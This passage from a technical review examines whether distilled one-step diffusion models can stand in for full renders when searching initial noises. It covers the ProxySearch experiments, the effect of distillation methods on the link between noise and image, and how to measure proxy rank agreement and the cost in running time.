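The teacher's first step predicts brightness, saturation and contrast at least as well as the distilled model does. This makes sense because one large step gives a blurry average image with about the right overall brightness but hardly any edges. Distillation adds sharp detail, and agreement on edge density rises from 0.08 to 0.23 on FLUX and from 0.06 to 0.24 on SD3.5. On FLUX, agreement on sharpness and compressibility also roughly doubles.

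Different teachers respond differently to the same noise. Kim and Lee gave FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5 identical noise arrays and found that the brightness of the finished images had a correlation of only 0.26 between the two models. The correlations for the other seven statistics were between −0.07 and 0.07. The brightness a noise produces therefore depends largely on the model, and a distilled model is useful because it keeps part of its own teacher's response.

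A predictor that works directly on the noise can also learn some of this response. Kim and Lee trained a simple regression for each prompt on 38 features of the noise, such as the mean and spread of each channel. On noises left out of training, its brightness predictions agreed with the teacher's images at 0.39 on FLUX and 0.55 on SD3.5. Agreement fell to between 0.15 and 0.18 when they tested a regression trained on one teacher against the other. The regression also needs full renders for training, whereas a search can use a released distilled model immediately.

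These controls covered only the eight statistics, so they don't show whether one step of the undistilled teacher would rank the learned scores any better than the proxy does. The two-step FLUX.1-dev result from Duan and colleagues makes that seem unlikely. With only 12 prompts, small differences in the table are also uncertain.

### Screening by brightness and contrast

Kim and Lee's remedy, ProxySearch, uses the proxy only for statistics and leaves the learned scores to full renders. The user gives a prompt and a target, such as a brightness of 0.72 and a contrast of 0.26. Putting the request in the prompt is unreliable, because even prompts that say "dark" or "bright" produce images that vary widely in brightness. The search then works as follows:

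1. Draw 64 noises and make a one-step image from each with the distilled model.
2. Measure the brightness and contrast of each image and add up its distances from the two targets.
3. Keep the eight noises with the smallest totals.
4. Render these eight in full with the teacher, and deliver the image with the highest accurate score.

For example, a preview with a brightness of 0.60 and a contrast of 0.22 has a distance of 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. If s_j is a statistic, τ_j is its target and F_one is the one-step renderer, the two stages are

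$$S = \text{the 8 noises with the smallest } \sum_j \big|s_j(F_{\text{one}}(z,c))-\tau_j\big|, \qquad z^* = \arg\max_{z\in S} R\big(F_{\text{full}}(z,c)\big).$$

The method doesn't need a weight to balance the target against the reward, but the number of noises kept still affects the balance. Keeping fewer gives a closer match to the target but leaves fewer images to choose from by reward. The method also doesn't guarantee reaching the target, because the closest eight might all be far from it.

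The main experiment used FLUX.1-dev at 1024 pixels, all 553 GenEval prompts and two targets, one bright and one dark. The baseline rendered eight noises without screening and chose among them using the same reward. GenEval's reward measures whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, so its scores are percentages.

| Reward for the final choice | Distance, best of 8 | Distance, ProxySearch | Reward, best of 8 | Reward, ProxySearch |
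|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.302 | 0.233 | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| PickScore | 0.297 | 0.232 | 24.14 | 24.14 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

ProxySearch reduced the distance to the target by 21 to 23 per cent. This improvement is statistically very clear, but more than three-quarters of the original distance remains. The small differences in reward are within the margin of error.

The 64 previews did not raise the reward, so for someone who wants only a higher PickScore, they gave no advantage over rendering eight random noises. ProxySearch avoids the weakness found in the ranking test, but only by changing what the proxy is used to find. Choosing by a learned score still requires full renders.

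Kim and Lee checked that the improvement came from the screening and not from the larger pool. In a pilot with 50 prompts and the same two targets, they rendered all 64 noises in full and chose by GenEval alone. The distance was 0.306, compared with 0.304 for eight noises and 0.230 for ProxySearch. Choosing among the 64 full renders by both distance and reward lowered the distance to 0.143, but took 6.9 times as many steps as ProxySearch. ProxySearch achieved about half of that reduction.

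A simple photo edit competes well with ProxySearch. In a different pilot at 512 pixels, adjusting the brightness and contrast of the best teacher image reduced the distance to 0.066, compared with 0.230 for ProxySearch. The full edit lowered PickScore from 23.18 to 22.95, whereas ProxySearch scored 23.26. A milder edit reached a distance of 0.218 and a PickScore of 23.19, with the same GenEval result as ProxySearch, 89 per cent. The edits needed no extra sampling steps, but the image they started from came from 16 full renders, while ProxySearch used four.

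Kim and Lee also tested two other generators, but only on the bright target and with 50 prompts. ProxySearch reduced the distance by 41 per cent on SD3.5 and by 12 per cent on SDXL, which is consistent with rank agreement on brightness being high for SD3.5 and low for SDXL. The GenEval score fell from 92 to 88 per cent on SD3.5 and from 83 to 81 per cent on SDXL. With so few prompts, these drops could be due to chance, but they could also reflect a small real loss.

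### How much time the screening takes

Eight 50-step FLUX renders take 400 denoising steps, and the 64 previews add 64 more, an increase of 16 per cent. The measured time rose by about 24 per cent, from 186 to 230 seconds on an A100. Including decoding and text encoding, each preview takes about as long as one and a half denoising steps.

For the other generators, the number of network passes understates the extra time even more. On SD3.5, where a full render has only 28 steps, the previews add 29 per cent to the number of steps. But the teacher runs its network twice per step for guidance and the one-step proxy runs it once, so network passes rose by only 14 per cent, from 448 to 512, while measured time rose by 28 per cent. On SDXL, network passes rose by 8 per cent and measured time by 49 per cent. The times are approximate and leave out scoring, because Kim and Lee estimated the baseline's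 time from a shared set of renders.

### What people noticed

Kim and Lee also asked 20 volunteers from their lab to compare images from ProxySearch with the baseline's best of eight. The volunteers saw the prompt and the requested look, such as "dark and moody", and chose the image that better fulfilled the request. They preferred ProxySearch in 71.7 per cent of 600 judgements. Kim and Lee included only pairs in which ProxySearch had clearly moved the image towards the requested look, so the result shows how people respond when the method works but not how often it works.

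The preference varied a lot between looks. ProxySearch won 88 per cent of judgements for dark images, 86 per cent for warm colours and 82 per cent for cool ones. For bright, high-contrast images it won only 48 per cent, no better than chance. This look was one of the two targets in the main experiment, so a smaller numerical distance doesn't always produce a difference that people value. Kim and Lee have no explanation for this, but note that the two images in a pair rarely both reached the bright target.

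The same volunteers compared ProxySearch images with teacher images that an ordinary edit had pushed towards the requested look. The researchers told them that one picture was an edited photograph and asked which looked genuine, although the generator had made both. The volunteers chose the ProxySearch image 84.2 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for searching instead of editing, but the comparison for bright and dark looks used the full edit instead of the milder one that had done well in the pilot.

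In a separate pilot, five people compared pairs of photographs without seeing the prompt or the requested look, and chose the one they preferred overall. They picked ProxySearch's photograph in 88 of 180 pairs.

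## What distillation does to the link between noise and image

Kim and Lee found that when noises are ranked by the brightness of the images they produce, a distilled model's ranking somewhat matches its teacher's, but when they are ranked by learned scores, the two rankings hardly match. The training method may be part of the reason. Some methods train the distilled model to reproduce the teacher's image from each noise, while others train it to produce any image that the teacher might have made for the prompt.

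### Matching the teacher's path

*Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2022) describes an early method that trains a network to reach in one step the point its teacher reaches in two. The new network becomes the teacher for the next round, so each round halves the number of steps. The method works only with a deterministic sampler, because a sampler that adds fresh noise has no single point to match.

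Consistency distillation aims for the end of the path directly. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of random processes, uses the method and gives its central requirement, that every point on one denoising path must lead to the same clean image. If x_t and x_s are two points on the teacher's path for prompt c, the distilled model f must satisfy

$$f(x_t,t,c) = f(x_s,s,c), \qquad f(x_0,0,c)=x_0.$$

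The second condition stops f from giving the same answer for everything. Together they force f to turn the initial noise into the teacher's image for that noise. In training, the teacher takes a short step from x_t to a slightly cleaner point x̂_s, and the distilled model adjusts its weights θ to lower the loss given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), here without its weighting factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x_t,t,c),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat x_s,s,c)\big)\Big].$$

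Here d is a distance between images and θ⁻ is a running average of the model's recent weights, which keeps the target steady.

How closely the final image matches the teacher's depends on a chain of comparisons between neighbouring points, and the mismatches can add up. Over 50 comparisons, a mismatch of half a per cent of the brightness range at each one could leave the final image off by 25 per cent of that range.

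Multi-step sampling and changes in guidance weaken the link further. When a consistency model takes several steps, it usually makes a clean image, adds fresh noise and denoises again, so the result depends on the later noise as well as the initial noise. Developers also tend to train the model on the teacher's path at a particular guidance strength, and a final render with different guidance follows a different path.

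### Matching the collection of images

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares all the images the distilled model makes for a prompt with all the images the teacher makes. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026), which describes the distillation of a recent image generator, writes the goal as minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{distilled}}(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x\mid c)\big).$$

Nobody can compute this directly, so the developers add random noise to the distilled model's images and run two networks on the noisy images. The teacher estimates which direction of change would make a noisy image more probable among the teacher's own images, and a helper network estimates the same for the distilled model's images. The developers use the difference between the two estimates to adjust the distilled model's weights.

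Adversarial training replaces the helper with a discriminator D, a network that learns to tell the distilled model's images from real or teacher-made ones. The distilled model F_one then learns to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log D(F_{\text{one}}(z,c))\big].$$

In both formulas the initial noise z only provides variety, so neither loss would change if two noises exchanged images. Any link to the teacher's pairings has to come from some other part of the training. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) describes such a part in the original DMD, a stored set of noises and matching teacher images that the distilled model also had to reproduce. Jia and colleagues note that DMD's successor, DMD2, dropped this requirement to improve image quality. Adversarial methods often include a second loss too, so we can't tell how closely a model follows its teacher just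 from knowing that its training was adversarial.

Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, prove that the DMD loss does not depend on which noise produces which image, and illustrate this with a circle. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the teacher maps a noise (x, y) to the point on the circle in the same direction. A distilled model that maps each noise to the opposite point produces the same collection of points, so its loss is zero. If the score is a point's horizontal position, this model ranks the noises in the reverse of the teacher's order. If the model instead rotated the teacher's points by a quarter turn, the two rankings would be unrelated.

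### Distilled models that copy anyway

In practice, Li and colleagues found that DMD models often keep the teacher's pairings of noise and image, which they call copying. They trained a teacher on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, and distilled it into a one-step model using the DMD loss alone. The two models usually produced almost the same image from the same noise.

Their measure, pairing inefficiency, compares the actual pairs with the best possible ones:

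$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average squared distance between images from the same noise}}{\text{average squared distance under the best possible pairing}} - 1.$$

An inefficiency of 0 means that no reshuffling could bring the two sets of images closer together. Li and colleagues measured 0.037 on MNIST, using 1,000 noises and an eight-step teacher. On a toy dataset of points in a chessboard pattern, the distilled model also reproduced the teacher's distribution, but with an inefficiency of 8.55, so it had largely reassigned the noises.

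The two figures aren't quite on the same scale. A thousand points cover a flat chessboard so densely that the best pairing leaves very small distances, which makes any other pairing look much worse by comparison, while a thousand digit images are far apart however they are paired. Even so, 0.037 is still strong copying.

Li and colleagues suggest that the distilled model copies its teacher because a one-step network cannot easily find a different arrangement that fits. If noises are mapped evenly onto a square, a model can swap neighbouring points in the middle and still cover the square evenly, but near an edge most changes would push points outside or leave a gap. They suggest that image collections in many dimensions have a great deal of edge. In line with this, the distilled model moved closer to its teacher's images for digits far from the bulk of the training data. Better-trained teachers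 also produced more copying, with the inefficiency falling from 1.05 to 0.037 as the teacher's training went from 1,024 to 8,192 rounds.

This evidence is correlational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The starting point may also matter, because their distilled model begins with the teacher's weights, so its first images are the teacher's one-step predictions from the same noises. That can't be a full explanation, because the chessboard model began the same way and still drifted.

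They also found copying on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, but did not test text-to-image models. Wang and colleagues' preview experiments provide a rough check. On Stable Diffusion, images from a DMD2 model and a latent consistency model both differed from the finished images by a typical pixel error of about a quarter of the brightness range. If these models copy, they do so loosely. The consistency model was barely closer, even though, unlike the DMD2 model, it was trained to match the teacher's endpoint.

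### Weaker responses to a change of noise

In *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied larger text-to-image models and reached a gloomier conclusion. They generated images for many prompts from 10 fixed noises and trained a classifier to identify which noise each image came from. They trained and tested it on images from the same model in one test, and in the other trained it on images from the teacher, Stable Diffusion 2, and tested it on images from the distilled model. Guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time. The last column below shows a separate test of layout control, in which the user encodes object positions in the initial noise and a detector checks whether the objects appear there (higher is better).

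| Model | Noise identified, own classifier | Noise identified, teacher's classifier | Layout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.7% | – | 6.6 |
| SD-Turbo | 77.8% | 63.2% | 3.0 |
| SwiftBrush | 52.9% | 45.8% | 3.8 |
| SwiftBrush v2 | 76.5% | 67.6% | 2.9 |
| TCD | 87.3% | 84.5% | 4.8 |
| LADD | 87.6% | 83.7% | 5.0 |
| LADD with GAD | 92.4% | 87.4% | 5.8 |

Noise had less influence on the image in all the distilled models, and layout control declined most. But the middle column is evidence that these models kept part of the teacher's link between noise and image. Even without the remedy in the last row, a classifier trained only on the teacher's images identified the noise behind a distilled image 46 to 85 per cent of the time. It had to work across many different prompts, so it probably relied on general features such as colour and the placement of large shapes.

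Huang and colleagues blame training that compares one output at a time. A small network that can't reproduce every sharp change in the teacher's output learns a smoother version, which they describe as flattening. They include distribution matching in this criticism, although Li and colleagues' proof shows that its loss doesn't compare individual outputs.

Their remedy, Geometry-Aware Distillation (GAD), adds a loss on differences. It nudges the noise from z to z′ and asks the distilled model to change its output as the teacher does:

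$$\big\|\,[F_{\text{one}}(z')-F_{\text{one}}(z)]-[F_{\text{full}}(z')-F_{\text{full}}(z)]\,\big\|^2.$$

For models with several steps, they apply this to the noisy array at each step. Rewarding any large change worked less well. It gave the most varied images but lowered the CLIP score from 33.4 to 31.8, because the changes no longer had to be the right ones.

The word "flattening" does not fit one of their own measurements well. On the generator PixArt-α, a distilled model's response to a nudge was 98 per cent as large as the teacher's, but the cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.012, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. GAD raised the similarity only to 0.014. The distilled model's average output error was nevertheless low, so a close match between its image and the teacher's is a poor guide to how either image would change with the noise, which is what a search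 depends on.

Huang and colleagues also picked noises that worked well for the teacher and gave them to the distilled models. Models trained with GAD usually scored higher, but GAD also improved their images from ordinary noises, and the test didn't compare the picked noises with random ones. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher's good noises also working well for the distilled models.

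### The first step

Several groups have traced the loss of variety to the start of denoising. Gandikota (2026), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that distilled models fix the structure of an image almost immediately, whereas the original models form it over many steps. Using the original model for only the first step restored the variety.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured the diversity of images from a four-step DMD version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They made 10 images per prompt and defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the images' DINOv3 features, which describe content and layout. The distilled model scored 0.214 and the teacher 0.269. When the teacher handled the part of denoising covered by the first step and the distilled model did the other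 three steps, diversity rose to 0.312. Replacing more of the distilled model's steps with the teacher's added little.

The form of the DMD loss helps explain why variety disappears. Suppose a teacher draws horses facing left half the time and right half the time, and the distilled model draws only the left-facing ones. Each image is likely under the teacher's distribution, so the KL divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would make the divergence infinite, because the teacher produces images that the distilled model never does. The DMD loss is still lowest when both directions appear, but the penalty for leaving one out is small.

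Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CrossDistill*, saw the same thing in video generation. After a small fraction of the denoising, a DMD model had turned different noises into similar states, while a consistency-type model's states remained distinct. They therefore used a consistency loss for the first step and DMD for the rest. Reversing the order reduced variety and quality. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, also give the first step its own training target, taken from the teacher.

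Tang and colleagues' ReSeed repairs a finished model instead. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the output of each block of the network, during the first step only, and leaves all the original weights alone. If the teacher carries noise z to the point x₁ while the time falls from t₀ to t₁, training lowers the average squared difference between the distilled model's first velocity and

$$\bar v = \frac{x_1 - z}{t_1-t_0}.$$

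This is the single velocity that would take the distilled model to the teacher's point in one step. On FLUX.1-dev the adapter has 233,472 parameters, about 0.002 per cent of the network's size, and training used 8,000 prompt-noise pairs.

| Distilled model | Diversity before | With ReSeed | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.283 |
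| FLUX.1-dev (SenseFlow) | 0.158 | 0.234 | 0.242 |

FID improved in all three cases, while PickScore and HPSv2 fell slightly, by at most 2.8 per cent. The added numbers are the same for every noise, so they can't carry information about any individual noise. The frozen network must still respond to the differences between noises, and the adapter changes how it responds.

ReSeed is relevant to search because it trains on matched pairs, which should bring each distilled image closer to the teacher's image from the same noise. Tang and colleagues found that differences between noises after the first step became more like the teacher's, and they link the recovered variety to this closer match rather than simply to larger responses. For finished images, however, they report variety and quality, not resemblance to the teacher's image or rank agreement. Diversity exceeded the teacher's on both Stable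 Diffusion models, so greater variety does not by itself show a closer match to the teacher.

Duan and colleagues' selection test on FLUX indirectly supports this, because the noises selected with the distilled model schnell were better when the teacher handled the early steps.

### How copying and lost sensitivity fit together

Li and colleagues' measure, pairing inefficiency, can't detect when a distilled model copies its teacher's images but moves them all closer to the average image. If the model halves every image's difference from the average, the images lose three-quarters of their variance. But each distilled image still has its own teacher image as its best partner, so pairing inefficiency is exactly 0.

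Even halving would not disturb the order of a score that rises steadily with some feature of the image. The order suffers when a model keeps some features and changes others. Let b stand for the features it copies, such as overall brightness, and e for those it effectively draws afresh, such as whether a hand has five fingers. If b, e and the fresh draw e′ are independent with variance 1, and a fraction w of the accurate score's variance comes from b, then

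$$A=\sqrt{w}\,b+\sqrt{1-w}\,e, \qquad P=\sqrt{w}\,b+\sqrt{1-w}\,e',$$

and the correlation between the accurate score A and the proxy score P is w. On this reading, a rank agreement of 0.12 means that copied features account for about an eighth of the variation in a learned score. For brightness on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where Kim and Lee measured 0.80, they account for about four-fifths. The same pair of models can thus agree well on one score and hardly at all on another.

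The prompt makes the task harder because it already fixes the subject and much of the composition, so the candidates in a search differ mostly in the remaining features. Li and colleagues found stronger copying when they gave the model a class label, but a label such as "7" constrains the image much less than a detailed prompt does. Strong guidance also narrows the range of images. Copying on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a distilled version of FLUX will rank 32 renderings of one prompt correctly.

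Training the model to follow its teacher's path doesn't seem to be enough either, judging by Hyper-FLUX's weak results in Duan and colleagues' test.

### Similar images in a different order

As an invented example, suppose a distilled model reproduces four finished images of a cat with a pixel error of 1 per cent of the brightness range. In image A, it also smears one eye, which covers a thousandth of the picture, with an error of 50 per cent. The average squared error for A is about 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00035, which gives a PSNR of 34.6 decibels, a far closer match than any of the distilled models above achieved.

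| Noise | Accurate score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.40 | 7.28 |
| B | 7.35 | 7.36 |
| C | 7.30 | 7.33 |
| D | 5.10 | 5.15 |

The proxy ranks the images B, C, A, D, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4. Among the three good images alone, it is −0.5. The ordinary correlation is still above 0.99, because both scores put D far below the rest.

If a score changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, and every distilled image lies within ε of the corresponding finished image, each proxy score differs from the finished image's score by at most Lε. The proxy is guaranteed to rank two candidates correctly only if their finished images' scores differ by more than 2Lε. Pixel similarity makes ε small, but L can be large when the score depends heavily on a small area, such as a face.

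The reverse can also happen. If a model mirrored every image from left to right, its outputs would differ greatly from the finished images pixel by pixel. But a scoring model whose scores barely change when an image is flipped would rank both sets in almost the same order.

In Jia and colleagues' few-step tests, pixel error poorly predicted how well a sampler ranked the noises, and two other similarity measures, LPIPS and SSIM, were no better. LPIPS compares images through a vision network (lower is better), and SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark (higher is better). On SDXL without extra guidance, three-step DPM-Solver++ ranked the noises far better than three-step DDIM but scored worse on both LPIPS (0.609 against 0.580) and SSIM (0.518 against 0.566).

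Swapping near-equal candidates does little harm. In the cat example, the search returns B instead of A, a regret of 0.05. Kim and Lee's distilled models missed most of the attainable gain in ImageReward, so they must also have misranked candidates of clearly different quality.

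## Measuring the gap and what closing it costs in running time

The experiments on rough images are hard to compare because some measured the score of the finished image and others measured rank agreement or regret. The last column of the table below shows how much running time each search saved compared with rendering every candidate in full.

| Experiment | Rough image, finished image | Search | Result | Saving |
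|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, SDXL | 4-step distilled, 50 steps | SES, 200 candidates | Beat other searches using the same proxy; no rank agreement reported | 85% of time |
| Ye and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 10-step solve, 50 steps | SES, 200 candidates | Beat best-of-N with full renders; no rank agreement reported | 80% of steps |
| Kim and Lee, FLUX.1-dev, learned scores | 4-step distilled, 50 steps | Best-of-32 | Rank agreement 0.10 to 0.12; −1% to 22% of attainable gain | 88% of time |
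| Kim and Lee, FLUX.1-dev, brightness and contrast | 1-step distilled, 50 steps | 64 previews, then 8 full renders | Rank agreement 0.56 and 0.31; distance to target down 21% to 23% | 85% of time |
| Jia and colleagues, SDXL | 3-step corrected, 60 steps | Best-of-8 | Rank agreement 0.42 | 82.5% of steps |
| Jia and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 4-step corrected, 28 steps | Best-of-8 | 47% of attainable ImageReward gain | 73% of steps |
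| Jia and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 4-step distilled, 28 steps | Best-of-8 | 20% of attainable ImageReward gain | 73% of steps |
| Wang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | 8 steps, 40 steps | A person views up to 10 images | Slightly more attempts needed | 42% to 50% of time |

The savings are all large, but they don't measure how well a search selects images. On FLUX, the corrected previews captured more than twice as much of the attainable gain as the distilled model in the same number of steps. A more useful comparison is with the number of full renders that could be completed in the same time.

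### Why the results need not conflict

Ye and colleagues conclude that rough images preserve the ranking of candidates, whereas Kim and Lee find almost no agreement on learned scores. But the two groups tested different proxies. On FLUX, one ran the teacher for 10 steps and the other ran a distilled model for one or four steps. On SDXL, both used distilled models, but the models were trained with different methods. The prompts also differed, and SES compares candidates that share most of their noise, while the ranking test used independent noise for each candidate.

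The two groups also measured different things. A search can improve the final score even when the proxy ranks the noises badly, so an improvement over no search is weak evidence that the proxy ranks them well. On SDXL, best-of-200 with full renders raised the aesthetic score by 1.13 points. Under the normal selection model, a proxy with a correlation of 0.12 would still achieve 12 per cent of that gain, or 0.14 points.

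A search that learns from earlier rounds may also get more out of a weak proxy than best-of-N does. At a correlation of 0.1, best-of-200 gains 0.27 standard deviations. Keeping the best five of 10 candidates, as SES does in its first round, raises the average accurate score by only 0.07, but twenty such gains would add up to 1.5. That total is optimistic, because later gains shrink as the candidates become more alike. Systematic errors would also build up over the rounds.

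On FLUX, the simplest explanation is that 10 steps of the teacher predict the finished image much better than a few steps of a distilled model. The question is still open on SDXL because Ye and colleagues do not report rank agreement for their four-step model.

### How to measure the gap

The following test works for any generator, proxy and scoring model:

1. Collect about 100 prompts of the kind users will enter, and save 32 initial noises for each.
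2. Render every noise with the proxy and with the full sampler, using the resolution, guidance and step count of the images that users will receive.
3. Rate both sets of images with the same scoring model.
4. Compute the rank agreement for each prompt and average it.
5. For each pool size N, record the proxy score and accurate score of the proxy's choice, the best accurate score in the pool, the regret and the share of the attainable gain.
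6. Rate the chosen images with other scoring models and, if possible, show them to people.

Saving the noise arrays is safer than saving the seeds. Kim and Lee generated some of their noises from a seed that changed whenever the program restarted, so they cannot recreate several of their pools. Rendering some of the noises in full twice also helps, because no proxy can be expected to match the full renders better than they match each other. When Kim and Lee did this for 64 images per generator, the two rankings agreed at 0.96 or better on every pixel statistic. If a language model does the scoring, it should also grade some images twice without re-rendering them.

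The test prompts should not have been used to train the proxy or to choose its settings. Jia and colleagues trained their FLUX previews on one set of prompts and tested them on another, PartiPrompts. Images chosen with corrected previews averaged 1.410 on ImageReward, compared with 1.323 for images chosen with plain four-step previews. The correction also helped at 768 by 768 pixels, although the training images were 512 by 512. At the larger size, the chosen images averaged 1.247 with the correction and 1.125 without it.

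### Following the score as the search grows

A single pool size can hide over-optimisation, so the test should cover several. The same 32 renders are enough for all of them. Sort the n candidates for a prompt by proxy score, with the highest first. If a search draws N of them at random, the probability that candidate i has the highest proxy score is

$$p_i = \binom{n-i}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

The average accurate score of the proxy's choice is the sum of each candidate's accurate score times p_i. Sorting by accurate score instead gives the average for the best candidate in the pool. This method uses every possible subset, so luck affects its estimates less than estimates from only the first N noises.

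For the four bicycle images in the opening example, the results are:

| N | Proxy score of choice | Accurate score of choice | Best accurate score | Regret | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 6.47 | 7.27 | 7.55 | 0.28 | 62% |
| 3 | 6.73 | 7.08 | 7.78 | 0.70 | 28% |
| 4 | 6.90 | 6.80 | 7.90 | 1.10 | 0% |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the accurate score peaks at two candidates and then falls back to its starting value. With real data, only a fall in the average accurate score over many prompts would be good evidence of over-optimisation.

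Regret can rise even when searching harder improves the result. In Kim and Lee's FLUX test, ImageReward regret rose from 0.61 with eight candidates to 0.77 with 32, but the accurate score also rose. The share of the gain went from 11 to 22 per cent on FLUX and from 27 to 29 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Kim and Lee did not report the proxy scores of the chosen images, which would have shown how much the proxy overrated them.

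### Looking at the top candidates

An average correlation can be high just because the proxy gives failed images low scores. For a search, it matters more whether the images with the highest proxy scores include the best finished images. A simple check is to count how often the image with the highest accurate score is among the proxy's top five.

With 32 candidates, a random choice of five would include the best image 16 per cent of the time. Under the normal model, choosing the proxy's top five raises this to about 21 per cent at a correlation of 0.1, 42 per cent at 0.4 and 81 per cent at 0.8. If the result were much lower than the measured correlation predicts, the proxy would be worse at the top of its ranking, where a search uses it.

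The other scoring models in step 6 check for scoring error, as in Ma and colleagues' cross-scoring.

### How certain the results are

The prompt affects all 32 of its images, so they are not independent tests, and a confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If every prompt uses the same 32 noises, the noises also limit the precision. Kim and Lee therefore resampled noises in their experiment, which used 12 prompts and a shared set of noises.

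With 100 prompts and 32 noises each, the 95 per cent intervals for average rank agreement extended 0.03 to 0.04 either side of the estimate, which is precise enough to tell a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.4. A test of this size needs 3,200 full renders, which would take about 20 hours on FLUX with one A100, at 23 seconds an image. One-step previews would add about 37 minutes.

Comparisons between two proxies should use the same prompts and noises for both. In Jia and colleagues' FLUX test, images selected with corrected previews scored 0.109 higher on ImageReward than those selected with the distilled model TDD-FLUX. The interval for the difference was 0.065 to 0.151, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

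Testing many measures makes a chance finding more likely. Kim and Lee compared ProxySearch with full-render search on six quality measures under three rewards, which gave 18 intervals for the difference between the methods. About one of these should exclude zero by chance, and two did. One of those two was for a small gain in ImageReward, where the median difference was zero.

### From steps to seconds

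Kim and Lee give the cost of a search as N times the number of steps in a preview plus K times the number of steps in a full render. A formula for time needs more terms:

$$T = e + N\,(s_c g_c p_c + d + v) + K\,(s_f g_f p_f + d + v).$$

Here, s is the number of steps, g is the number of network passes per step, and p is the number of seconds per pass. The subscript c marks cheap renders and f marks full ones. Decoding an image to pixels takes d seconds, scoring it takes v, and encoding the prompt takes e. If the search makes only one full render, it can skip the final scoring.

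Comparing step counts overstates how much time previews save, because d and v don't shrink with the number of steps. On SDXL, a one-step preview needs a hundredth as many network passes as a full render, but Kim and Lee's timings imply that it took about a sixteenth as long, even without scoring. Part of the difference is avoidable, because their program encoded the prompt again for every preview.

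In Bucciarelli and colleagues' tests of the one-step generator SANA-Sprint, passing the compressed image directly to the scoring language model cut the time per candidate from 277 to 138 milliseconds. Decoding and re-encoding the image had therefore taken about half the time. Decoding alone took about 125 milliseconds, judging by the time needed to finish the winning image. An extra denoising step took about 50 milliseconds.

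Removing a stage doesn't always save time. On another generator, PixArt-α-DMD, scoring took 165 milliseconds when the language model took the compressed image as input and 145 milliseconds with the usual method. This generator's compressed image was larger, so the language model had more to process. The only reliable way to measure the saving is to time the whole search on the hardware that will run it, after a few warm-up runs.

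Ye and colleagues count images scored instead of denoising steps. This is a fair way to compare search methods that use the same renderer, but it counts a four-step image the same as a 50-step image. They acknowledge that the count may not track running time.

### Costs that come before the search

Some proxies also need training. Jia and colleagues trained their SDXL correction on 4,000 prompts at five guidance scales, which would require about 20,000 full renders if each combination needed one. Once trained, the correction added almost no running time. On FLUX, four denoising steps for eight images took 1.740 seconds with it and 1.739 without.

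Released distilled models need no further training, but they still need the ranking test. If a proxy search reaches the quality of 17 full renders in the time of eight, it saves the time of nine renders per prompt. At that rate, about 360 searches would make up for the time spent on the 3,200 renders in the ranking test, and about 2,200 searches would make up for 20,000 training renders, not counting the training itself.

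### Three ways to spend the same time

Suppose a full render takes 60 steps and a preview takes three. For now, ignore decoding and scoring. Eight full renders take 480 steps, and the same budget could pay for either of two other plans:

- 140 previews and one full render: 140 × 3 + 60 = 480
- 60 previews and five full renders: 60 × 3 + 5 × 60 = 480

The plan with five full renders is a two-stage search. It scores previews with the same model as the finished images, fully renders the five noises with the highest proxy scores, and delivers the image with the highest accurate score. ProxySearch works the same way but uses the previews to match a target brightness and contrast.

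Under the normal selection model, the best of eight full renders is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a random image. With 140 previews and one full render, the average gain is 2.63r, where r is the correlation between the proxy and accurate scores. At r = 0.4 the gain is 1.05, less than with eight full renders.

For the two-stage plan, let a be the average proxy score of the K noises that the search keeps, in standard units, and u the variance of the proxy scores within that group. The gain is approximately

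$$ra + m_K\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u},$$

where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers. The previews contribute ra by favouring better noises, and the full renders contribute the rest by finding the best image among those kept. For the top five of 60, a is about 1.79, u about 0.17 and m_5 1.16. At r = 0.4, the previews contribute 0.72 and the full renders 1.08, a total of 1.80.

| Correlation r | 8 full renders | 140 previews, 1 full render | 60 previews, 5 full renders |
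|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

To beat eight full renders, the plan with one full render needs a correlation above 0.54, while the two-stage plan needs only 0.15. At a correlation of 0.4, the two-stage plan gains as much as about 17 full renders, which would take more than twice as long.

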